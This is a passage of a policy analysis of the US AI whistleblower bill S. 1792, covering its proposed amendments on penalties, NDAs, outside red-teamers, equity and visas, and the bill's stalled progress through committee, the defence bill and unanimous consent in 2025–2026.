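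If S. 1792 had been law, she would first have had to show that her objections were protected. Her concerns about child safety might have qualified if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a federal law, or that the company was neglecting a substantial and specific danger to the public. She would only have needed to tell a manager. SB 53 would have helped her little, because ordinary harm to children from a consumer product does not meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

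She would next have had to show that the objections contributed to her dismissal. Timing can be enough to get a complaint through the first stage of an investigation, but it may not be enough to win the case. If she succeeded, OpenAI would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A well-documented finding of discrimination could meet that standard even if executives were also glad to see her go, but a poorly supported or hurried one probably would not.

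Gitau and colleagues also propose a presumption, borrowed from California's SB 497, that would help workers in her position. If an employer took action against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, the law would presume that the report was the reason unless the employer rebutted this. The presumption might add less than it appears to, because S. 1792 already places a heavy burden on the employer once the worker has shown that the report was a contributing factor. It would help most when timing is the worker's only evidence.

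The 90-day presumption might also encourage tactics its supporters would not like. A company could wait until the ninety-first day to dismiss someone, and an employee who expected to be fired could send a report to gain three months of presumed protection. Judges can recognise both tactics, but only after somebody has paid for litigation.

### Whether a company would feel the cost

For a large AI company, the payments in S. 1792 are small. If half of the workers a company punished filed complaints, and a fifth of those received $500,000, the expected cost of punishing one worker would be 0.5 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $50,000. Gitau and colleagues similarly compare a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion a year that a company spends on stock compensation. The payout would be 0.01 per cent of that spending.

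They propose fines as well as compensation. For each violation, the Labor Department could fine an individual up to $10,000 and an organisation up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Executives would notice a fine of that size. But S. 1792 covers almost every employer, so a supermarket chain could face the same maximum after a dispute over its scheduling software. The fines may also be unconstitutional. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose penalties for securities fraud without a jury trial, and an employer would probably raise the same objection to a fine from the Labor Department.

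The paper also proposes prison sentences for managers who knowingly and wilfully retaliate. There is a precedent in Sarbanes-Oxley, which allows up to ten years for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues expect their version to work mainly through deterrence, with few prosecutions. Their proposal sets a maximum of one year for the basic offence and five years for an "aggravated" one, which includes any retaliation over a report of a substantial and specific danger. S. 1792 is meant to protect exactly that kind of report, so retaliation would often count as aggravated. Such severe penalties could make managers avoid all decisions about an employee who had raised a concern, and could lose the bill votes.

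Publicity and litigation may deter large laboratories more than damages do. A lawsuit lets the worker's lawyers demand internal emails, and laboratories compete for researchers who may care how a company treats its critics. OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements in 2024 after press coverage, though no court had ordered it to pay. These pressures work poorly on companies that the press doesn't cover.

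### Silence before any report

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn* that he saw no giveaway to industry in S. 1792, and that the most that could be said against it was that it did not go far enough. Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps, the first being agreements that discourage people from reporting at all.

S. 1792 would do little for a researcher who was deciding whether to call a regulator and feared being sued over her NDA. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO report, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. They recommend a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in its 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

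Gitau and colleagues offer wording that would forbid any agreement that workers could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report. Most employers could easily comply by adding a sentence to their standard contracts. Enforcing the ban would be harder. Rule 21F-17 works because the SEC looks for contracts that violate it and brings cases itself. S. 1792 relies on workers to complain, and a worker who has stayed silent and kept her job has little reason to do so. Congress would have to give an agency the power to act without waiting for a worker to complain.

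A law could also require every confidentiality agreement to include a plain notice of its protections. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already requires a notice of its own immunity. An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue an employee for taking trade secrets, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees. That gives companies a reason to include the notice without creating a new offence, though employees might overlook it among the other papers they sign on their first day.

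### People the developer does not pay

The second gap affects the outside specialists whom laboratories rely on to attack their models and look for weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can revoke these researchers' access or suspend their accounts, and that independent researchers who probe a system without an invitation risk a lawsuit. They accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to revoke access, but they worry that a company could use the same rules against a researcher who had found something inconvenient.

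The proposed amendment would protect anyone to whom an employer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. It would also treat a developer as a researcher's employer if the developer's contract let it influence her work, whether or not it paid her. Gitau and colleagues cite three precedents. The federal contractor law protects employees of subcontractors and grantees, Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

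Those precedents all involve employees, so they support protection for an evaluation firm's staff better than for an unpaid academic. The wording may also be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. A customer who clicks "accept" to try an unreleased model could count as having a written agreement, and might then have a claim whenever the company closed his account. A researcher who has no agreement and finds a flaw in a public model would still have no protection, a risk that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

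The remedies are also a problem, because double back pay is worth nothing to an outside evaluator the company never paid. She would need a court to restore her access to the company's models, but a company that expected such orders might invite fewer outsiders to test them. Congress could limit that risk by covering only formal safety evaluations and letting the developer end access for a documented security reason. It could also let evaluators go straight to court, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the Labor Department has little experience with complaints that aren't against an employer.

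### Shares in private companies

Equity is the third gap. Using figures submitted by employees, Gitau and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic have a median total pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar rights. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees often depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy some of their shares. Sayidali and colleagues argue that control over these sales gives companies unusual power over their staff.

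A worker who lost her equity might recover it under S. 1792 as it stands, but the law is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. They propose expressly including equity in the bill's definition of back pay, which would entitle the worker to double the equity she lost.

Their argument that existing remedies would cover only 20 to 30 per cent of the real loss needs qualification. On their own figures, cash makes up 43 to 56 per cent of an Anthropic engineer's annual pay, so doubling only the cash would give her 86 to 112 per cent of her total pay for the time she was out of work. A clear rule would matter most if the company also cancelled shares she had earned in earlier years, or if the shares rose sharply after she left, because her loss would then be much larger than the award.

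The main practical objection is that private equity is hard to value. If a company's shares triple in value between the dismissal and the judgment, the parties will fight over which price to use, and doubling the award will double the amount in dispute. A court could avoid part of this fight by ordering the company to restore the shares themselves. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that expressly lists cancelling equity as a form of retaliation, which would be simple and probably worthwhile. That sentence should also mention tender offers, because a company that left a former employee's shares alone but never let her sell them could hurt her almost as badly.

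### Channels that employees can trust

An anonymous channel lets someone raise a concern without first working out whether a statute protects her. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committees of listed companies to provide one for concerns about accounting, and SB 53 requires one at large frontier developers. Running it costs a company of that size little. But anonymity can fail, and a worker whose manager has guessed her identity must then prove that he guessed. If she had signed her report, she could at least show that the company knew who wrote it.

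There is little good data on how many AI employees know about these channels or trust them. The think tank Doteveryone surveyed 1,010 British technology workers for a 2019 report. Of those who worked on AI, 59 per cent had worked on products that they thought might harm society, and about a quarter of that group had left their jobs as a result. The survey suggests that many people resign over a concern, but it is too old and too broad to describe today's frontier laboratories. A better survey would ask about particular channels and report answers by company. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. If respondents volunteered instead, they could differ from their colleagues in ways that the margin of error would not reflect.

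*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) includes requirements for notifying employees and for the agency that receives their reports. For AI, the agency would need staff who can read an evaluation and tell whether it matters. The European Union's AI Office already runs a specialised channel for AI whistleblowers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long taken safety allegations from workers. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary would be a natural choice. However, the House text would have to change to require the office to review employees' warnings and allow it to receive them before an incident.

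Recruiting the staff would be expensive. The general federal pay scale stops below $200,000, far less than the $557,000 that a typical Anthropic engineer reportedly earns, so the agency would need special salaries or experts on loan. An administration could also underfund or ignore a single designated office. Congress could reduce that risk by adding the agency to S. 1792's existing list of recipients and keeping members of Congress on it.

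An employee may want legal advice before reporting a concern. The engineer who fears an escape does not suspect that anyone has broken the law, so she could not safely assume that the federal immunity for trade secrets lets her show her lawyer the test results. Extending the immunity to cover disclosures about substantial and specific dangers would cost the government almost nothing. Companies might object that this would give more people access to their secrets, but lawyers already have a professional duty of confidentiality.

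S. 1792 does not ensure that workers can pay for a lawyer, since it awards fees only to those who win. The European Union's whistleblower directive requires member states to provide free information and advice. In the United States, AIWI connects insiders with lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for legal defence. It also runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. A public programme could help more people, but it would need annual funding and might attract workers with ordinary employment disputes.

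### Workers on visas

A foreign employee who is dismissed can also lose her right to stay in the country. Many workers at frontier companies hold H-1B or similar visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. An H-1B worker who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. S. 1792 would make her wait 180 days before she could go to court.

Gitau and colleagues would let a foreign worker stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint was pending, if she made a credible showing that retaliation threatened her immigration status. They model this on the POWER Act, which they call a direct precedent, but it is a weak one because it is itself only a proposal. Critics could say the amendment would encourage foreign workers to file complaints in order to stay longer. The credible-showing requirement reduces that risk, but it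 would give immigration officials a role in judging disputes about AI safety. It would also draw a fairly uncontroversial employment bill into the argument over immigration.

### Monetary awards

S. 1792 does not offer whistleblowers rewards. Luskin explains that Congress typically creates them when it passes overarching standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. Legal 500 notes that some AI workers could already earn money under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. An engineer might use it if her company lied to a federal agency about a product it was selling, but she could not use it to report a dangerous model if the company had been honest about it.

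The same problem limits any programme modelled on the SEC's, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their reports help to produce. A danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty, so there would be no award. Awards would make more sense alongside the FRONTIER Act, which allows penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a developer reported a stolen model 30 days late and paid the maximum of $30 million, an award on the SEC's terms would be between $3 million and $9 million.

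Sums like that might persuade an engineer to risk her shares. They might also tempt her to wait for the violation to continue and the penalty to grow, even though an early warning would be far more useful. Congress could discourage delay by reducing the award for each month that an employee knew about the problem and told nobody. It could instead pay a fixed amount for a warning that leads a company to correct a serious danger, whether or not anyone broke the law. An agency would then have to decide how serious the danger had been, often without an accident as evidence.

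## What happened to the bill in the 119th Congress

Public records show no vote on S. 1792 in committee or in either chamber, so Congress has not had to decide on any of these amendments. The bill's sponsors began seeking committee approval in May 2025, tried to add their proposal to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and asked for unanimous consent that September. The bill was still pending in early November, and it expires when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

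### Referral to the labour committees

According to the U.S. Senate record, the Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) on 15 May 2025, the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate normally assigns a bill according to its main subject. The bill's stated purpose is "to prohibit employment discrimination" against whistleblowers, and the Labor Department would handle their complaints, so it suited HELP, which covers labour issues.

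The referral to HELP took control of S. 1792 away from its main sponsor, Grassley. He could hold a Judiciary hearing on AI whistleblowers in general, but only HELP could mark up the bill, meaning amend it and vote on it. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, chairs HELP and decides which bills it considers.

If Grassley had written S. 1792 as an amendment to the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley, the Senate might have sent it to his own committee, Judiciary. That committee approved the text that became the section in 2002, and the section is part of the federal criminal code, even though the Labor Department handles complaints under it.

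The companion bill, H.R. 3460, had a similar problem. It went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce, which neither Obernolte nor Lieu chairs.

### The letter to Cassidy

Later in 2025, the 22 organisations that support the bill wrote to Cassidy, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. They included whistleblower groups such as the Government Accountability Project and The Signals Network, and AI policy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Secure AI Project. The National Decency Coalition and the Young People's Alliance also signed.

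The groups argued that employees, "rather than regulators", had consistently been among the first to warn about the technologies they were building. They mentioned engineers who exposed powerful AI models that companies had released without proper safeguards, former staff who revealed data on digital harms to young people, and researchers who came forward when companies ignored serious risks. They wrote that many of these disclosures concerned conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal.

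The letter's examples are hard to assess because the passage Grassley's office quoted names no company or employee. The data on young people may well have come from social media companies rather than AI developers.

### No known hearing or markup

HELP appears to have taken no action on the bill for at least its first year. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker last updated on 5 June 2026, listed the referral as the only action and showed no Senate floor debate. A hearing or markup would normally have appeared there too. It is less certain that the committee did nothing after June, but Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

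The bill also gained little support in the Senate. It had added one cosponsor since introduction, a Michigan Democrat, bringing the total to seven senators including Grassley. It had then gone 258 days without gaining another. Only one of the HELP Committee's 23 members, a Republican, was a cosponsor.

Of the committee's 23 members, 22 had not cosponsored S. 1792, which suggests that its sponsors had not built much support in the first place they needed it. Cassidy was among the 22, and he had little reason to give committee time to another chairman's bill with so few cosponsors among his members. Senators can vote for a bill without cosponsoring it, however, so these numbers do not show that the committee opposed it.

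Legisletter also lists one organisation that reported lobbying on the bill, BSA The Software Alliance, a trade association for business software companies, which mentioned S. 1792 in eight filings. Federal lobbying reports identify the bills a group discussed but do not have to give its position, so the filings are not evidence that BSA opposed the bill. They do show that BSA was following the bill closely, though it said little about it in public.

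A committee can stop a bill by never scheduling it. The chair does not have to give a reason, and no senator has to vote against protecting whistleblowers. Cassidy may have disliked the bill, or he may have thought other matters were more urgent, since his committee also handles health care, schools and pensions.

If a Senate committee doesn't act on a bill, a senator can introduce a new copy and have it placed directly on the list of bills ready for the floor. But the majority leader would have to schedule time for it, and if any senator wanted to delay it, supporters would need 60 votes to end debate. Few leaders would spend several days of Senate time on a fairly small employment bill.

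### The defence bill as an alternative

The sponsors could use the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, to avoid both the committee and a separate floor debate. Sayidali and colleagues describe the protections in Grassley and Coons's amendment, SA 6115, as nearly identical to those in S. 1792, and thought the NDAA gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

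Many other senators also tried to amend the defence bill. The Senate numbers its amendments in order, and Grassley and Coons submitted both SA 6115 and SA 6444 on 24 June, so senators must have submitted at least 330 amendments that day. Grassley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, were also promoting two packages of six other bills for the defence bill, on subjects that included online child exploitation, retail theft and sexual deepfakes, according to EIN Presswire's *Grassley, Durbin Advance Bipartisan Packages in National Defense Authorization Act*. Their announcement did not mention AI whistleblowers.

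The Senate had to agree to start debating its bill, S. 4784, before anyone could add SA 6115 to it. A senator could then have called up the amendment and asked for a vote. Party leaders usually allow separate votes on only a few amendments to the NDAA. Most of the others that succeed go into a large package that the leaders of the Armed Services Committee put together and the Senate adopts by unanimous consent.

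The proposal would have been difficult to add to that package without HELP's cooperation. The leaders of the defence bill normally ask other committees to approve amendments on their subjects, so Cassidy would have had another chance to stop the proposal. Any single senator could also have objected to including it.

Asking for a separate vote was also risky, because once the Senate votes to limit debate on a bill, it can consider only germane amendments, meaning those closely related to the bill's subject. SA 6115 might well have failed that test if, like S. 1792, it covered almost every private employer. To avoid this risk, the sponsors would have needed a vote before the Senate limited debate, or an agreement to consider the amendment anyway.

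### The failed vote in July

The Senate never reached that stage. *Defense Readout* (2026), a defence policy briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the dates and votes for the two versions of the bill.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Senate Armed Services Committee sends S. 4784 to the full Senate | 18–9 in committee |
| 24 June | Grassley and Coons submit SA 6115 | None |
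| 14 July | Senate fails to start debate on S. 4784 | 50–46, with 60 votes needed |
| 22 July | House passes its own defence bill, H.R. 8800 | 216–212 |

Democrats blocked the Senate defence bill because they objected to its overall spending level and to the conflict with Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The bill would authorise about $1.14 trillion, roughly 28 per cent more than the year before. A proposal on AI whistleblowers was a very small part of what senators were considering.

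The July vote therefore does not show whether senators supported SA 6115. A Democrat who wanted to protect AI whistleblowers could still have voted against debating the defence bill because of Iran. The sponsors had attached their proposal to that bill because it was so important to Congress, but its importance also gave Democrats a reason to block it over much larger disputes.

The Senate had not returned to S. 4784 by mid-November, so nobody could call up SA 6115. The amendment is almost certainly not in the Senate's version, because the Armed Services Committee had sent its text to the full Senate nine days before Grassley and Coons submitted the amendment, and the full Senate never amended that text.

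H.R. 8800 is a separate bill, so a Senate amendment could not have changed it. House members could have added similar protections, but neither Greenberg Traurig nor Legal 500 mentions any in its account of the House bill. Both accounts focus on the main defence issues and could have left out a minor employment provision.

### The attempt at unanimous consent

Legal 500 reports that in late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent before Congress left for its recess. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending in November, so the attempt must have failed.

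Legal 500 does not give the date of the attempt, the objector's name or the reason for the objection. No Congressional Record entry or statement from Grassley's office with these details has been found. It is also unclear whether Grassley offered S. 1792 as introduced or a revised version.

The lack of a public record could be due to how he made the request. A senator can ask for unanimous consent on the Senate floor, where anyone who objects has to do so openly and the Congressional Record prints the exchange. But party leaders usually check first by sending the bill to every senator's office and asking whether anyone would object, which senators call "hotlining". If someone objects privately, the sponsor may never make the request on the floor.

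In 2011 the Senate adopted a standing order that requires senators to disclose such objections, generally within two session days. Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had campaigned for the change for years. But the order has no penalty for senators who ignore it, and enforcement depends largely on their colleagues.

Guessing who objected would be unwise because the objector could have been from either party and could even have supported the bill's aims. Senator Rand Paul objected to the "kill switch" bill that month, but that is not evidence that he opposed whistleblower protection.

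Senators object to these requests for many reasons, such as disliking a single sentence, wanting a committee to examine the bill first, or hoping to get something unrelated in return. The last two could have applied to S. 1792. Since the bill was probably still in HELP, Grassley would also have needed the Senate's consent to remove it from the committee, and a HELP member might have objected to that alone.

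A dispute over data centres that month shows how an objection can be part of a negotiation. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill on data centres' energy costs that the House had approved 417–3. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed that the Senate pass his own bill instead. Another Republican objected to that, and neither bill passed. When Republicans later forced a recorded vote on the House bill, they got 57 of the 60 votes needed to advance it.

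The attempt to pass S. 1792 may have left even less evidence of what senators thought. A recorded vote would have shown how many supported the bill, but one objection shows only that at least one senator was unwilling to let it pass at that time and in that form.

Grassley had good reason to try unanimous consent when he did, because senators were about to leave to campaign for the November elections and the procedure can take only a few minutes. A separate AI safety bill was unlikely to move faster. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, an original sponsor of S. 1792, had stalled. The two expected no committee action on their bill before the election.

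But the timing also helped anyone who wanted to stop S. 1792. Earlier in the year, Grassley could have offered changes to satisfy the objector and tried again a few weeks later, but in late September he had only a few days. Even if the Senate had agreed, the House would have had to pass the same text before it could become law.

### Negotiations on the final defence bill

The sponsors had another chance to pass the proposal after the election, through the defence bill. Staff from the House and Senate Armed Services Committees had been negotiating a compromise since September, although the full Senate had not passed its version. Congress has completed several recent defence bills this way. The negotiators can add provisions that neither chamber has approved, so the July vote did not completely rule out the whistleblower proposal.

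The decision rests mainly with the "Big Four", the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees. They are Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. Legal 500 reported in mid-November that the four planned to meet for the first time on the remaining disputes later that month and hoped to agree on a text within a couple of weeks. It did not expect either chamber to vote before December.

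Neither Grassley nor Coons is one of these negotiators. They can ask for their text to be included, but so can the sponsors of many other proposals. The negotiators also usually want approval from the committees that handle the subject. For S. 1792, those are HELP and the House Committee on Education and Workforce, which received the original bills. Using the defence bill would let the sponsors avoid a committee vote, but Cassidy and his House counterpart could still keep the text out.

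No public account up to 1 December places the whistleblower text in the final bill. Legal 500 lists total spending, Iran, shipbuilding and the military's right to repair its equipment among the major unresolved issues. Neither its list nor Greenberg Traurig's includes AI whistleblowers. These omissions are only weak evidence that the text was left out, because negotiators could accept a minor provision without much public discussion.

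By contrast, supporters of restrictions on AI chip exports were openly campaigning to add them to the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were circulating revised versions of several chip proposals. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions. The campaign shows that AI provisions could still enter the bill in November, though a late addition may need similar support. No party leader seems to have publicly asked for the whistleblower text to be added.

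Sayidali and colleagues saw the defence bill as the best chance for the whistleblower protections to reach a vote. If the negotiators included them, Congress would vote on the defence bill as a whole, with no separate vote on the protections. Members who opposed the protections would have to reject a bill of more than $1 trillion to block them, and most probably would not. This is the defence bill's main advantage for the sponsors.

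The negotiators could also leave the text out without explaining why, just as they excluded preemption of state AI laws from the previous year's defence bill. They often drop provisions that might delay an agreement or that another committee opposes. Supporters would then have to accept the final bill without the protections or vote against all of it, which few would do.

The defence bill itself might fail. Legal 500 considers enactment likely, though probably only after negotiators remove or change some of the more partisan House provisions. Smith has said he is unsure whether President Trump would sign a compromise. Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021, and Congress overrode the veto on New Year's Day, two days before that Congress ended. A veto in late December 2026 would leave similarly little time for an override.

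If Congress passes no defence bill by 3 January, or passes one without the whistleblower text, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposal in the next Congress and seek cosponsors again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the labour committees that would receive the new bills will have new chairs.

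## Whether bipartisan support can become a law

S. 1792 has sponsors from both parties. The outcomes of other whistleblower and AI bills suggest what else it would need to become law.

### Why both parties are interested

Grassley worked on whistleblower protection long before AI became an issue. He helped write the 1989 law that protects federal employees, and he co-chairs the Senate Whistleblower Caucus with Ron Wyden. In October 2025 the two senators filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to apply the "contributing factor" test to federal employees who report problems as part of their normal duties, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Grassley has also introduced a bill to write that test into the statute. He would therefore probably resist a compromise that set a higher burden of proof for AI safety evaluators, whose job is to find problems.

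Senator Chuck Grassley said in an interview about S. 1792, published by his office, that a whistleblower "can be anybody", though most of those he deals with work in government. He seems to see the bill mainly as a way to extend the long-standing principle of protecting whistleblowers to the AI industry. That view may appeal to Republicans who do not want to regulate AI.

Marsha Blackburn, another Republican sponsor, has openly distrusted technology companies. When Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, she objected that his compromise could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports. Her amendment then removed the moratorium. Other Republicans who opposed it worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate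 strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). None of these statements was about whistleblowers, but senators who distrust technology companies have good reason to want to hear from those companies' employees.

Obernolte has made the clearest national security argument. Legal 500 reports him saying that as AI becomes more deeply embedded in infrastructure, "those who identify potential threats" must be able to speak without fear. Those threats could include model theft, though he did not mention it. The bill's specific protection for reports of security lapses is the best evidence that its sponsors care about theft.

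Democrats' interest in labour rights is harder to document. The bill deals with employment, and the National Employment Law Project supports it, but the sponsors' announcements focus on secrecy and danger. Among the sponsors, Obernolte, a Republican, came closest to a labour argument when he briefly mentioned fairness at work. Coons was concerned that regulators and the public know too little about AI, which is closer to a safety argument. Dick Durbin, who is not a sponsor, has said that "reining in Big Tech and protecting child safety" transcends party (EIN Presswire).

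A senator who worries about Chinese spies and one who worries about workers can both vote for the same ban on retaliation. But the agreement may not extend much further. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes lawmakers as "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. Each provision that sponsors add, such as large fines or limits on state law, gives someone a new reason to oppose the bill.

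### What voters said about AI

Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. That gives the new Congress a reason to act on AI, but it is weak evidence of support for protecting whistleblowers. A voter who was angry about electricity bills and one who feared a rogue AI system could have given the same answer. A useful survey would describe the protection, explain what it might cost employers, and ask whether it should cover dangers that break no law.

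### How comparable bills have fared

Congress has recently advanced some bills on whistleblowers and on technology, while blocking others that also had support from both parties.

| Measure | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor whistleblower bill, 2016 | Permanent protection for most federal contractors' staff | Both chambers passed it by December 2016 |
| Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 4631) | Protection when a federal employee orders the retaliation | The Senate passed it; the House postponed its vote on 30 November 2026 |
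| DEFIANCE Act | Action against sexual deepfakes | The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Limits on what data centres add to energy bills | The House passed it 417–3; it fell three votes short in the Senate |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A "kill switch" for advanced AI models | One senator blocked it on 16 September 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Management of AI risks | One senator blocked it on 29 September 2026 |
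| Cruz–Klobuchar proposal | Federal safety rules for AI companies | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

The 2016 bill is an encouraging precedent because it passed in the short session between an election and the start of a new Congress. Its sponsor, Senator Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, said that support solidified after the Government Accountability Office examined how the Energy Department handled retaliation at its nuclear sites. The auditors reviewed 87 complaints from 10 sites and found that the department had issued only two violation notices in 20 years, according to Wise (2016), in *Whistleblower protections expanded to include government contractors*. The bill also stopped contractors from charging taxpayers for their legal defense against retaliation claims, which shows that Congress was willing to make companies pay more once an official report had documented the problem.

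The current contractor bill, S. 4631, would add to those protections. An earlier bill with the same name, S. 874, went through the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the Congressional Record shows that no senator objected when Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked to take it up. Rand Paul, who chairs that committee, was willing to let a whistleblower bill through, though he blocked John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill in September.

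The House debated S. 4631 on 30 November under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, said an inspector general had found that gaps in protection discouraged contractors from coming forward, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, also spoke for the bill. It won a voice vote, but Grothman then pointed out that too few members were present, and the House postponed the final vote, which it had not held by 1 December. Grothman had brought the bill to the floor, so he was probably asking for a recorded vote and not trying to stop it. If all 433 current members voted, the bill would need 289 votes to pass.

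The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act after a visible scandal in which users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without their consent (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But in June Grassley and Durbin were still trying to add the act to the annual defence bill, which suggests that the House had not passed the act. Even if S. 1792 won unanimous consent in the Senate, it could also stall in the House.

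### What separated the successes from the failures

The subject of a bill seems to matter more than its sponsor. Mark Warner's AI bill failed in the last week of September because Cruz objected, Belmore reports, but the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency. In 2024 Cruz and a few other Republicans had also kept several AI bills out of legislation that Congress had to pass, including one to authorise a federal AI safety institute. Those bills had broad bipartisan support and industry backing, but Cruz saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024).

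The proposal that Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated in 2026 was much more ambitious. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government stop unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who called the proposal the only viable option before 2027. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

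Both parties wanted to tell voters that they had acted on energy costs, but the data centre bill failed because they disagreed over how strict it should be. CBS News reports that it would have required state regulators only to consider new standards, and Senate Democrats rejected it because companies would not have had to comply.

The whistleblower bills required less of Congress because they protected people who report problems without requiring it to decide how a technology should work. The contractor bills also amended an existing law and were supported by an official finding that workers needed more protection. A handful of cases cannot prove that these features decided which bills became law, and contractor bills have another advantage because they concern public money.

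S. 1792 has some of the same strengths. It imposes no technical rules, and most of its procedure comes from older laws. But it would cover almost every private employer, and its supporters have no official audit of retaliation at AI companies. The nearest equivalent is the Government Accountability Office's March 2026 report on nondisclosure agreements. A congressional investigation of how AI companies treat staff who raise concerns could help S. 1792 as the 2016 audit helped contractors.

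### The new majorities

In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, counting two independents who vote with them. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker. House Democrats have chosen Katherine Clark as majority leader, which gives her control of the House calendar, according to CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026). Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority, announced the rest of his team on 3 December (Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026)).

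A Democratic majority doesn't guarantee the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. If all 56 Democrats and independents supported S. 1792, it would still need four Republican votes. The three original Republican sponsors would bring the total to only 59.

It is also unclear whether all three Republican sponsors will still be in the Senate. The terms of Grassley, Josh Hawley and the Democrat Brian Schatz run beyond 2027, but Blackburn and Klobuchar both ran for governor in 2026, and either would have to leave the Senate if she won. If Klobuchar left, the talks with Cruz would also lose their leading Democrat. Blackburn's departure would leave the bill with two of its original Republican sponsors, so its supporters would need to find at least two more Republicans even if every Democrat supported it.

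Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island is likely to succeed Grassley as chair of the Judiciary Committee, because Durbin, its senior Democrat, is retiring (The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026)). Grassley may not remain the committee's top Republican, because Senate Republicans limit how long a member can lead a committee from the minority. He has already spent about six years in that position and would probably need a waiver. He could still sponsor the bill and gather votes for it, but he would lose some ways to promote it, such as calling hearings.

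The HELP Committee matters more to S. 1792, and its new leadership was less certain in early December. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, is the committee's senior member on the Democratic side and the natural candidate for chair. He has long campaigned for workers' rights, but he had not cosponsored S. 1792 by early June. A Democratic chair therefore might not give the bill priority over health care or wages.

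Both parties informally settle most committee posts in the weeks after an election and confirm them when the new Congress meets, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Until then, it is hard to know which Republican on HELP would negotiate over the bill.

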